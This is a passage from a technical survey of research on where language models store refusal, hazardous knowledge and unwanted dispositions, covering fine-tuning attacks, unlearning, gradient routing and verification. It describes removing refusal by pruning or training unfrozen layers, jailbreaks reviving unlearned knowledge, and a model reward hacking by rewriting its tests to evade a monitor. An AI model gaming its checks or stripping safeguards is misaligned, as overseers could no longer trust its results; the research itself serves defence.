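Lu and colleagues therefore constrain the result of the computation instead of its location. During fine-tuning, they penalize any change in the model's final hidden state on a few harmful prompts. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the average rate of harmful answers was 5.7%, compared with 70.7% without a defence, and performance on the intended tasks was about the same. The penalty applies to the hidden state used to predict the first word of the answer, so it does not directly constrain later words.

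This penalty and the projector work only if the provider runs the training, because anyone with the weights can train without them. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) considers a compromise in which a developer releases most of the weights and locks a small safety-critical part. It excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the locked part, on the grounds that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. If the locked part is only frozen, an attacker may not need to do any of those things, since Lee, Lee and colleagues made a model stop refusing by training only the unfrozen layers.

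Some defences also assume that a subspace found before fine-tuning stays relevant afterwards. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) extracts one from a guard model, which checks whether requests are harmful, and keeps it fixed throughout fine-tuning. The method multiplies the average difference between harmful and harmless activations by 5 so that it dominates the subspace. The main direction therefore separates the two groups largely by construction, and finding it is not evidence that it is the model's only way to tell them apart.

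### How sparse weights and shared directions can both exist

Wei et al. and Orgad et al. ended refusal by pruning small, selective sets of weights, but Ponkshe et al. found no subspace specific to safety. Part of this apparent conflict comes from how the researchers chose what to test.

Wei and colleagues also removed the single most important linear direction for refusal from each weight matrix, which cut average accuracy on ordinary tasks from 0.58 to 0.38. When they instead removed only the parts of the top six directions that were perpendicular to the 96 most important directions for ordinary tasks, accuracy stayed at 0.58 and the model complied with 71% of harmful requests. The strongest refusal directions were therefore shared with ordinary abilities, as Ponkshe and colleagues found, and Wei and colleagues found a part specific to refusal only after subtracting the shared directions.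 Ponkshe and colleagues ranked directions by how much alignment had changed them and did not make this subtraction, so their results count against the subspaces that many defences use but do not rule out a selective linear part.

The experiments also had different targets. Pruning is used to find what refusal depends on in the present model, which in the earlier example is the weight r. A filter has to block any change that would end refusal, including an increase in c, the general readiness to answer. Useful training may also need to raise c, so blocking every change to it would block useful learning. Therefore r can be a selective location for refusal even though no filter on updates separates harmful from useful learning.

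A small, selective set of weights is more useful for attack than for defence, because an attacker with access to the weights needs to find only one part that refusal depends on, while a defender has to protect every part whose change could end refusal. A more direct test would use the directions that Wei and colleagues isolated to filter updates from mixed training data. If refusal fails mainly because other parts of the network come to outweigh it, that filter should fail too.

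## Editing and unlearning at chosen locations

Knowing where a model stores something may help someone remove it, even if that location gives a defender little protection. Researchers who edit facts or unlearn hazardous knowledge estimate where an ordinary trained model stores the knowledge, then change the weights there. The most informative studies also change weights elsewhere to test whether the location mattered.

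### Causal tracing

Much of this research uses simple facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, and a method called causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again after adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
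3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one position in the text and a few neighbouring layers, put back the saved activations.

The tracing effect is the resulting gain:

effect = P(Seattle, noisy run with restored activations) − P(Seattle, noisy run)

If the probability rises to 0.401, the effect is 0.4, and the restored activations evidently carry information about the city. Repeating the third step for every position and layer maps where that information is during the run. This tests whether restoring particular activations is sufficient to raise the probability, and does not test the weights.

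Meng and colleagues found large average effects in early and middle MLP layers, and designed ROME, a method that edits one of those layers. ROME adds a rank-one update to the layer's output matrix so that the model gives a new answer. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, it edits layer 6 by default.

### Whether the traced layer is the best one to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, because an average over many facts could hide mismatches for individual ones. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then used ROME to replace each with a falsehood at nine layers. They scored each edit as a share of the largest possible gain, so raising the false answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.91 scores 0.9.

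Tracing effects barely predicted editing success, though edits should succeed more often at layers with larger effects if editing works best where the fact is stored. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

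These percentages somewhat exaggerate the contrast. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from the last layer's poor results. Hase and colleagues also ran more informative versions of the experiment, in which they used four editing methods to erase facts, strengthen them and force the right answer from a noisy prompt. In these versions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The clearest positive relationship came from the noisy prompts, the same kind of input that tracing uses.

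Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some of them happen to store it. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what another contributes. Suppose layer 15 adds 3 to the score for "Spain". An edit that makes layer 6 add 5 to the score for "Sweden" changes the answer, even though layer 15 still adds 3 to the score for "Spain".

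Tracing still helped to reveal that MLP layers are important at the last word-piece of the subject's name, and ROME works better when it targets that position. But locating information during a run is a separate problem from finding the best place to intervene. The experiments covered short factual statements in two models that are small by current standards.

### Forgetting with the right and the wrong weights

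Overwriting a model's answer may leave the original fact in the model. This matters little when correcting a mistake but defeats the purpose of unlearning. Lee, Hwang and colleagues asked whether choosing the right weights helps remove knowledge from a model in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025).

They divided each MLP block into value vectors. The block's output is

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

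Each v is a value vector, a fixed set of weights belonging to one neuron, and m is that neuron's activity for the current input. The researchers tried to make two models forget 10% of TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and keep the rest.

Forgetting more usually means retaining less, so an unlearning method can look good just because its inventors stopped at a convenient point. Lee, Hwang and colleagues measured the whole trade-off. They measured memory by extraction strength, the largest share of an answer that the model can complete exactly from the words before it. If the model needs the first two words of a ten-word answer, the score is 0.8. They mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in 21 proportions, plotted forgetting against retention for each mixture, and took the area under the curve. They also recorded TOFU's "forget quality" at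 the point where general performance had fallen to 95% of its original level.

The first experiment compared three published localization methods with random choice. In each case, 10% of the value vectors were updated with the same unlearning objective, which makes the unwanted answers less probable. Higher numbers are better in every column, so −14 is better than −16.

| How they chose the vectors | Llama-3.1-8B, area | Llama-3.1-8B, forget quality | OLMo-2-7B, area | OLMo-2-7B, forget quality |
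|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random choice did best on both measures in both models. In follow-up tests with fewer vectors or another objective, WAGLE's area was slightly larger than random choice's (by 0.005), but its forget quality was still worse.

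Perhaps the methods had simply picked the wrong vectors. Comparing them with one another could not settle this, because, as *LACUNA* (2026) points out, agreement between two localization methods does not show that either is correct. Lee, Hwang and colleagues therefore decided the location themselves:

1. They trained a model on only the 90% of answers it was meant to keep.
2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only those on the remaining answers, so everything the model learned in this step went into the chosen vectors.
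3. They made the model unlearn those answers by updating either the same vectors or an equally large random set that excluded them.

Knowing the true location barely helped. In 16 comparisons across two models, four unlearning objectives and two measures, the true location had the better average nine times and the random set seven times. No difference was statistically significant, and the largest difference in average area was 0.007.

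The objectives were based only on the model's final answers, so training may not have taken advantage of the right location. Lee, Hwang and colleagues therefore trained each MLP block in Llama to reproduce the output it had after step 1, before the model learned the unwanted answers. This worked about as well with the random vectors as with the true ones. The researchers conclude that no unique set of parameters has to change for a model to forget.

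This is close to a direct demonstration of degeneracy, since changes to two separate sets of weights led to similar functions. But the resulting models still differ, because updating only the random set left the vectors that had learned the answers unchanged. Other vectors must have compensated. For example, if a stored vector adds 6 to the score for an answer, another vector that is active on the same question can learn to add −6. The model then stops giving the answer, and a test of its outputs rates this as highly as deleting the 6. The main comparison did not test whether one model would recover the answers more easily than the other.

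The design also does not show whether the choice of layer matters, because both sets were drawn at random from the whole model and so would have had vectors in practically every layer. And ordinary training does not confine facts to a preset 10% of the vectors, though Lee, Hwang and colleagues chose that proportion partly because training only those vectors worked about as well as training all the weights.

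Location did matter in *Where Identity Lives* (2026), which studied how to make models that process both images and text forget particular people. Updating the MLP layers with the highest causal tracing scores produced substantial forgetting with little other damage. Updating middle-ranked layers caused too little forgetting, and updating random or low-ranked ones caused it only as the model also lost what it was meant to keep. Attention layers also had a strong peak in causal tracing, but updating them caused almost no forgetting. Causal tracing was therefore useful for choosing among MLP layers but misleading for choosing between MLP and attention layers.

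### Targeting the stage that looks up a fact

Tracing may mislead because recalling a fact takes several steps. When a model reads an athlete's name, early MLP layers add information about the athlete, including the sport. Later components extract the sport and turn it into the next word. Guo, Syed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) that methods that score components by their effect on the output tend to select the later extraction stage. Damaging that stage can block one route to the answer but leave the knowledge available through other routes.

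They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using 1,567 athletes from three sports. To find the lookup stage, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read an athlete's sport from each layer's activations. Probe accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two, so they treated the MLP blocks in those layers as the lookup stage. They then fine-tuned only the chosen components, with the same number of trainable weights whether they chose them from the lookup stage, by output-based methods or at random.

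In one experiment, the model had to forget which athletes play basketball. The table shows how often it still gave the right sport, first when prompted with the original wording and then when asked a multiple-choice question.

| Components updated | Original wording | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup stage | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Attribution patching (a faster approximation of tracing) | 0.0% | 76.7% |
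| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

Attribution patching looks perfect in the first column, but most of the answers remained in the model. Updating the lookup stage removed them much more thoroughly, and scores on a general knowledge test were about as high as for any other choice. But updating the whole model came fairly close, so part of the lookup stage's advantage over tracing comes from avoiding a bad location.

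The researchers then tested whether retraining could restore the forgotten knowledge. They edited models to associate 16 or 64 athletes with false sports, retrained each model on the true sports of half of those athletes, and tested it on the other half. Models edited at the lookup stage recovered about 20% of the forgotten answers, compared with up to 63% for models edited at the locations identified by causal tracing. But Guo and colleagues call the results of updating random components, random MLP blocks, all MLP blocks or the whole model competitive with those of editing the lookup stage. The relearning test is therefore good evidence that causal tracing identified poor locations to edit, but only weak evidence that the lookup stage is an especially good one.

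The probes give some further support. After edits guided by output-based methods, probes on early layers could still recover the original sport for almost every edited athlete. They recovered it least often after edits to the lookup stage, although in Gemma-2-9B they recovered it about as rarely after several unguided baseline edits.

These results are compatible with the finding that a random set of value vectors works as well as the true one. A random set spread across all layers includes vectors in the lookup layers, so it can stop a fact from entering the residual stream. It may matter which stage training changes, even if the exact weights within that stage do not.

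### Concept vectors

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked at the value vectors themselves. Multiplying a value vector by the model's output matrix gives a score for every word-piece in the vocabulary. For some vectors, the highest-scoring word-pieces share an obvious subject. For example, one vector's top word-pieces include "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand". The researchers call vectors like this concept vectors.

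They searched the 352,256 candidate vectors in each of Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, using GPT-4 and then their own judgement to select those that clearly corresponded to a concept. They then added noise to each selected vector and kept it only if the model's answers changed substantially for its concept but not for others. This left 285 concept vectors.

Most unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors. In Llama, the standard fine-tuning methods left each vector pointing in almost the same direction (a similarity of 0.999, where 1 is identical), but they did change the model's answers. Word overlap with the original answers, where 1 means the same answer, fell to between 0.12 and 0.25 for the target concept and between 0.17 and 0.30 for unrelated concepts.

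Damaging only the concept vector was far more selective. Scores for answers about the target fell to 0.53 in Llama and 0.33 in OLMo, while scores for unrelated answers stayed at 0.95 and 0.79. Damaging a different concept's vector left the target answers almost unchanged. So a single vector, less than 0.001% of the weights, can be necessary for much of what a model says about a concept. But many of Llama's answers about the target survived, and Hong and colleagues say that other parameters probably encode the concept too. They consider erasing the vector necessary but not sufficient for thorough unlearning.

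Jailbreak prompts can make the surviving vectors more active again. For ten concepts in Llama, one unlearning method reduced the vectors' average activity from 2.50 to 2.14, and the strongest attack raised it to 3.51. An attack that asked the questions in less common languages instead lowered the activity to 1.26, perhaps because the model relies partly on different vectors in those languages. If so, deleting the vector found in English might leave the concept accessible in another language.

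The benchmark does not measure how often knowledge has such a clear location, because Hong and colleagues deliberately left out concepts without one. The jailbreak tests also used ten concepts whose vectors held an unusually large share of the knowledge. If a model spreads knowledge thinly over many vectors, there may be no single vector worth deleting.

### Repeating the localization

Facts about invented authors, athletes and Harry Potter stand in for the knowledge that worries safety researchers. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) applied localization to WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They used Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-mini, which have about 4 to 8 billion parameters.

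They paired each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic. They copied each component's activations between the two runs in both directions, to test necessity and sufficiency, and added the two effects to score the component. The top 10% of components accounted for 24% to 31% of the total effect, and the top 30% for 54% to 63%, so the influence was concentrated but not confined to a few components.

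Das and Roy then repeated the localization four times for each subject in each model and compared the rankings. Runs on the same subject generally agreed more than runs on different subjects, so the method was detecting something specific to each subject. But some pairs of runs on the same subject agreed only weakly, and some pairs on different subjects were noticeably correlated. They call the result "reproducible, but not invariant". In a separate check, they measured the overlap between two runs by dividing the number of components both selected by the number either selected, and got averages of 0.65 to 0.74. If the two lists are the same length, they share about 79% to 85% of their components.

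Das and Roy attribute some of the disagreement to neighbouring components with similar influence swapping places in the ranking. Because every run examined the same trained weights, parameter degeneracy cannot explain the disagreement, and the test does not show whether a second model trained from scratch on the same data would keep its knowledge in the same components. Agreement between runs also does not prove that the location is right, since a method that always favoured the extraction stage would be consistent too.

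When Das and Roy changed only a few components, changing the selected ones reduced hazardous knowledge much more than changing random sets of the same size. In several cases, the gap narrowed as they changed more components. This narrowing may partly explain why the choice of vectors made no difference in the TOFU experiment, where each set contained 10% of them. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats evidence about location as one factor in choosing which weights to update.

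The partial overlap between subjects did not prevent selective unlearning. Targeting biology in Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy on biology questions from 64.8% to 37.8%, and accuracy on the other two subjects fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points. However, guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model probably kept some of the knowledge.

### What relearning can show

Relearning is strong evidence that knowledge survived when the retraining examples contain no information about the test questions. For example, knowing one athlete's sport doesn't reveal another's, so if retraining on half the athletes restores correct answers about the other half, those answers must come from something that was still in the weights.

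Relearning gives much less information about where the knowledge was stored. Suppose a model stores facts A and B in weights w_A and w_B, and multiplies both by a shared weight g before using them. Unlearning sets g to zero, which removes both facts from the model's answers. If an experimenter then retrains the model on fact A, w_A does not change at first, because the slope of the loss with respect to w_A is proportional to g. Training raises g instead, which also brings back fact B. An experimenter who looked for the knowledge in the weights that changed most would find g, even though fact B was stored in w_B throughout.

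*An Illusion of Unlearning?* describes a real case of this kind in classifiers. Changing only the final classification layer can reduce accuracy on the forgotten classes to almost nothing while preserving accuracy on the others. After other unlearning methods, a simple probe on the hidden features could still recover nearly the original accuracy. A probe can find a layer where the information is readable, but it does not identify the weights that put the information there.

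The test also needs suitable facts. Guo and colleagues could not use it when they had changed every basketball player's sport to golf, because a model that relearns "basketball" for half the players can reasonably guess it for the rest. But on a more varied set of facts, no model regained more than 7% accuracy, whichever components they had edited, and they concluded that the attack was too weak to distinguish between the methods.

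Das and Roy retrained their models on the hazardous subjects, each starting from about 40% accuracy. Their localized method delayed recovery compared with the other methods but did not prevent it. The slower recovery could mean that less knowledge survived, or that the same knowledge survived but was harder to recover through training. Retraining a model that had never learned the material would show how much of the recovery was new learning.

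## Models trained to store knowledge in a known place

Two localization methods can agree and both be wrong, for example by favouring neurons that a model uses for every memorized passage. *LACUNA* therefore argues that testing one method against another is circular without an independent record of where the model stores its knowledge. Researchers can create such a record by choosing the location before training and letting the relevant examples change only the weights there. Lee, Hwang and colleagues did this in a short fine-tuning run on text about invented authors. Other researchers have used this approach in longer training on ordinary text, either to make knowledge removable or to test localization methods.

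### Masking the gradient

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the technique that most of this work uses. Training normally calculates a gradient for every weight and updates them all. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example, where 1 lets an update through and 0 blocks it. The whole network still contributes to each prediction, but only the chosen region learns from the chosen examples.

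Suppose the network (r + f)·x is trained to compute 6x, and both weights start at zero. Ordinary gradient descent raises them equally, to 3 each. If a mask blocks updates to r, training raises f to 6 and leaves r at 0. Both networks compute 6x, but after f is set to zero, the first computes 3x and the second always outputs 0.

Developers can rarely label every relevant example, and gradient routing may help with the ones they miss. Once f has reached 6, an unlabelled example of the same task produces no error, so it does not change r. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They trained a 303-million-parameter language model and routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream. The other word-pieces most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

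They also routed 20 words such as "virus" and "genome" to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those neurons damaged ordinary text about as much as virology text, so they repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text. After they then retrained it on two virology examples, its loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology and 0.03 higher on ordinary text. The virology increase was still 0.17 when they left the 20 routed words out of the measurement, so the deletion had removed more than the words themselves.

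### Leakage and relearning

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that masks the gradients of the weights directly and covers every layer. It treats three kinds of training data differently:

| Training data | Weights used to make the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled for removal | All | Chosen region only |
| Labelled for keeping | All except the chosen region | All except the chosen region |
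| Unlabelled | All | All |

The rest of the network learns to work without the chosen region by training on the data labelled for keeping. After training, the researchers set that region to zero.

They first trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing Spanish. The chosen region in each layer was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons. They deliberately left some Spanish stories unlabelled, then measured how much Spanish remained after deletion:

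leakage = (Spanish text that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabelled Spanish text in training)

In one run, the model saw 144 million word-pieces of unlabelled Spanish, 20% of the Spanish in its training data. After deletion, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 word-pieces of it, a leakage of about 0.007 (965,000 divided by 144 million). Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Discarding the labelled stories instead would give a leakage of 1, because the model would learn normally from the rest. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, although all of these models are tiny.

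Shilov and colleagues then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, and retrained it on biology until it matched a model that had learned the subject normally. This took 350 steps, compared with 50 after a standard unlearning method called RMU. They also retrained models that had never seen the biology articles, a comparison that relearning tests often lack. These models took 325 steps, or 350 if they had also never seen the articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. By this measure, deletion left the model with little more biology than if it had never seen the articles.

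Confinement weakened the model's knowledge, especially of biology. Its general knowledge was about what an ordinary model would have reached with 5% less computation. Before deletion, its knowledge of biology was as weak as if it had trained with 85% less computation. The small region had therefore limited how much biology the model learned, and looser masks reduced this problem.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a related design in models of up to 5 billion parameters. The design adds a small removable module for each restricted subject, including virology and cybersecurity. With complete labels, removing a module worked about as well as never training on the subject. A simpler method also worked about as well. It trained a model without the restricted subjects, then added each one in a separate low-rank update.

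Routing had a clear advantage when half the labels were missing. After removal, the model performed on the restricted subjects as well as an ordinary model trained with 60% of the computation, compared with 85% for both alternatives. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies removable storage to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks for each word-piece.

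### Planted personal data

*LACUNA* uses masks to test unlearning methods that are not given the location of the knowledge in advance. The researchers took two partly trained OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and taught them the details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a separate random 5% of the eligible weights. All weights were eligible except those in the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two transformer blocks. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text mixed into the training could change any weight.

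The researchers then selected people for whom the model could recall an email address, birth city, phone number or driver's licence number. They tested whether each unlearning method could remove the details planted by three of the groups and keep those planted by the other three.

The researchers measured localization precision by comparing how much unlearning changed weights inside and outside the planted region. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen weight inside the region ranks above a randomly chosen weight outside it. For example, if two weights inside change by 5 and 2, and two outside change by 3 and 1, the inside weight ranks higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the score is 0.75. An unlearning method that ignores the region scores about 0.5. The researchers tried several ways of ranking the weights, some of which also considered whether a change reversed the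 original planting, and used the best score for each unlearning method.

AlphaEdit edits layers that causal tracing has identified as important, and MemFlex uses gradients to choose modules. SimNPO trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. OracleGrad knows the planted region and may change only the weights inside it. These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model:

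| Method | Word-pieces right in details to forget | Word-pieces right in details to keep | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63% | 59% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 37% | 98% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 18% | 100% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 2% | 100% | 0.915 |

SimNPO worked well judging by the model's outputs, since the model gave the forgotten addresses a probability of only 0.9%. But SimNPO's changes to the model were barely more concentrated in the planted region than they would be by chance. Precision scores were almost the same for the other details and for the larger model.

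OracleGrad's high precision is unsurprising, because the researchers specified which weights it should change. A more informative test is whether the forgotten details can be recovered. The researchers briefly trained each model to answer questions about other people whose details it had memorized, then made 200 attempts to extract the forgotten details. Models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many email addresses, those with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those with OracleGrad leaked the fewest. This suggests that unlearning lasts better when it changes the weights that store the knowledge.

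For phone and driver's licence numbers, however, SimNPO and OracleGrad were equally resistant, even though SimNPO's precision was still near chance. High precision is therefore not always needed to withstand this attack. In the smaller model, the two methods leaked the licence numbers of exactly the same people. Those numbers may simply have been harder to remove.

SimNPO also lowered the larger model's score on a general knowledge test by 25 to 31 percentage points, compared with at most 1.5 for OracleGrad, so some of SimNPO's resistance in that model could reflect general damage. But the two methods differ in training objective as well as location, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of knowing where the knowledge is stored. Running OracleGrad's objective on an equally large set of other weights would help to separate the effects of objective and location.

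### Many possible locations

The planted models are good evidence that a function does not determine where a network stores it. The researchers chose each group's weights at random, and all six sets could hold personal details. In preliminary tests, whole attention heads and neurons chosen at random worked about as well as scattered individual weights. Any group's details could presumably have gone into any of the six sets, although the researchers did not train a second model with the assignments swapped.

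This freedom has limits. Neither model memorized enough when each group had only 1% or 2% of the eligible weights, and both memorized more when training could change every weight. The planted weights also depend on the rest of the network to process the question and produce the answer.

As in the network (r + f)·x, the training procedure determines where knowledge is stored, because the same function can be implemented with the knowledge in different places. Developers can therefore choose where a model stores particular knowledge, even if ordinary training would have spread it widely, but they have to choose before the model learns it.

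### Where to edit once the location is known

*Storage Is Not Strategy* tested whether the place that stores a fact is the best place to remove it. The researchers planted invented facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in the model's main weights or in a low-rank update added to them. Their localization method distinguished the two places almost perfectly, scoring 0.981, where 0.5 is chance. They then tried to remove 36 facts by changing one place or the other, with about 6 million adjustable parameters in each case.

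Editing the low-rank update worked better for 35 of the 36 facts. The place that stored the fact was the better place to edit in only 17 cases. The paired design suggests that each place stored 18 of the facts. If so, agreement of about half is almost inevitable, because one place was better for nearly every fact. The result shows that how easily weights can be adjusted may matter more than whether they store the fact, but it does not show that accurate localization is misleading in general.

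This is consistent with the email result in LACUNA, because the two experiments measured different things. *Storage Is Not Strategy* scored how much the model forgot, minus the damage to its other abilities, and left stronger attempts to undo the forgetting for future work. An update can suppress a fact by changing other parameters to counteract it, which would score well until later training weakened the update.

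The same researchers also compared ten ways of choosing weights on LACUNA's larger model. A method called Projected Causal came first with one unlearning objective and eighth with another, while FILA moved from eighth to second. Random choice came ninth with one objective and tenth with the other. On questions adapted from TOFU, the dataset of invented authors, random choice came third with both objectives, which fits Lee, Hwang and colleagues' finding that it is hard to beat on that dataset. Whether localization helps therefore depends on the data and the objective, and can't be judged from a single benchmark.

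### Planted and naturally learned facts

Models learn planted facts differently from natural ones. Natural training can change every weight on every example, and one fact may appear in many kinds of text. LACUNA's training mixture contained about 3.4 billion word-pieces of personal details and related questions, or nearly 3 million per person. A model learns most real facts from far less text, alongside related facts that it can build on.

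The location is also artificial because the knowledge is stored in individual weights scattered at random across the network. AlphaEdit and MemFlex choose whole layers or modules, so they had little chance of singling out those weights. LACUNA also measured the two methods' precision within the components they edited, and it was no better. Still, a method that chooses whole layers or modules could fail on scattered weights and succeed on natural knowledge if that knowledge is concentrated in certain layers, as Guo and colleagues' results on athletes suggest it may be.

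Models with planted knowledge are better for exposing a bad test than for measuring how well a method would work on knowledge learned in ordinary training. SimNPO's results show that a model can produce clean outputs even when the method has changed mostly the wrong weights. Its score of 0.515 does not show where an ordinary model stores knowledge of pathogens, which may have no compact location. LACUNA acknowledges that storage in ordinary models may not be very localized, and suggests confining sensitive data during training instead.

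### Confining a disposition

Cloud and colleagues also tried to confine behaviour in a small agent that moved around a five-by-five grid. They wanted it to go to diamonds and avoid ghosts, but in only some episodes could they see which one it had reached. They routed these labelled episodes to separate modules and used only the diamond module after training. With labels for 5% of squares, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels.

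In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve Countdown puzzles in code and let it supply the test used to check its answer. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing a rule from the test, or solving an easier puzzle. An automatic monitor caught only the first method.

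Penalizing the cheating that the monitor caught taught the model to cheat differently, and the model removed the rule in about 26% of its answers. Ward and colleagues instead added two sets of neurons, one to keep and one to delete. Answers that the monitor flagged changed only the set to delete, while other answers changed both sets. The model still cheated in up to 38% of its answers during training, but deleting that set reduced all kinds of cheating almost to zero. After the deletion, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. Without this routing, the same design left cheating at about 22%.

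The experiment does not show that the deleted neurons had absorbed every kind of cheating. The model had learned an easy cheat that the monitor detected but did not penalize, so training put little pressure on it to learn the others. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory tests on small models, gradient size did not clearly separate the two sets of neurons.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts involved cheating, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those. When instructed to cheat on 99 new tasks, the routed model never did, whereas the untrained model and a model trained only on honest examples each cheated on about 30%. Deleting the neurons that store learned cheating should at best return a model to that 30%. The remaining weights must therefore have learned something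 that discourages cheating, perhaps by counteracting those neurons during training. The researchers did only one training run per method, and most methods had similarly low rates of cheating without the instruction to cheat.

None of these experiments confined refusal, which developers want to keep rather than delete. Routing refusal to a known region and freezing that region would probably fail for the same reasons as freezing refusal weights in an ordinary model, and it would give an attacker a single region to delete. The pruning experiments supported the opposite approach, spreading refusal over more neurons. Roland and colleagues do not know whether instruction training or reinforcement learning from human feedback would preserve the separation between their modules.

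Confinement suits hazardous knowledge and unwanted dispositions better, because developers want to delete them. But developers need to recognize at least some examples to route them. They can do this for virology articles and obvious cheating, but it is much harder for a hidden goal that rarely shows in the model's behavior.

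## Verification: what can be proved without knowing the location

Developers cannot confine a hidden goal to known weights if they cannot recognize it, but they may still be able to prove something about the model's behaviour. How much the proof must cover depends on which of three claims they want to make.

The first claim is that the network's function is safe on a stated set of inputs, for example that a·b·x never outputs more than 14 for x between 0 and 2. Degeneracy does not affect this claim, because the claim is only about the function.

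The second claim is that the weights contain no unsafe mechanism. Two settings of the weights can compute the same function even though only one contains such a mechanism. The network always outputs zero when (a, b) is (0, 0) or (0, 100), but at (0, 100) the large weight b takes effect as soon as a moves away from zero. A verifier needs either an exhaustive search or a complete account of the weights to rule out such dormant parts.

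The third claim is that the property will still hold after later changes to the weights. This depends on the neighbourhood of the current setting, and equivalent settings can have very different neighbourhoods. Suppose later training can move each weight by at most 0.1. From (2, 3), the product can reach 2.1 × 3.1 = 6.51, so the output stays below 14. From (0.06, 100), which also computes 6x, the product can reach about 16 and the output about 32.

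Even the first claim can be very hard to check. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) sets out the worst-case difficulty of such questions for ReLU networks, where checking safety on a set of inputs is co-NP-complete. One bad input quickly proves that a network is unsafe, but no known method can quickly confirm safety for every safe network. The difficulty comes from the number of ways the ReLU neurons can be on or off, which is about 10¹⁵ for 50 neurons. The check is easy for any one on–off pattern, because the network is then linear.

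Even if verification is hard in the worst case, most networks could be easy to check. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, adding small random noise to every weight does not remove the difficulty. The hard cases are therefore not just isolated parameter settings.

### The argument from equal scores

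Developers mostly test their models rather than proving anything about them. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that testing alone is not enough. Several of them work at Timaeus, a research organization that applies singular learning theory to AI safety.

Solutions with the same training loss can behave differently on other inputs. A safety test covers a limited set of inputs, so several of these solutions may pass it with the same score. When they do, the score does not show which solution training found.

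*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) divides the problem into two gaps. Two models with equal loss may behave differently on the training data, and two models that behave identically on that data may still behave differently in deployment. Its example of the second gap is a deceptive model, which acts like an aligned one during training and misbehaves later.

The problem comes from parameter settings that score equally but compute different functions, such as 6x and 6x² on the inputs 0 and 1. Wang and Murfet's trained bracket networks are another example, because they could fit the training data by either checking nesting or counting brackets. Settings that compute exactly the same function don't cause this problem, since they are equally safe on every input.

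On its own, however, the argument shows only that an unsafe solution could pass the tests. For any finite test, there is a function that passes it but is unsafe on other inputs. Whether developers should worry depends on how likely training is to produce such a function.

### Whether training settles the choice

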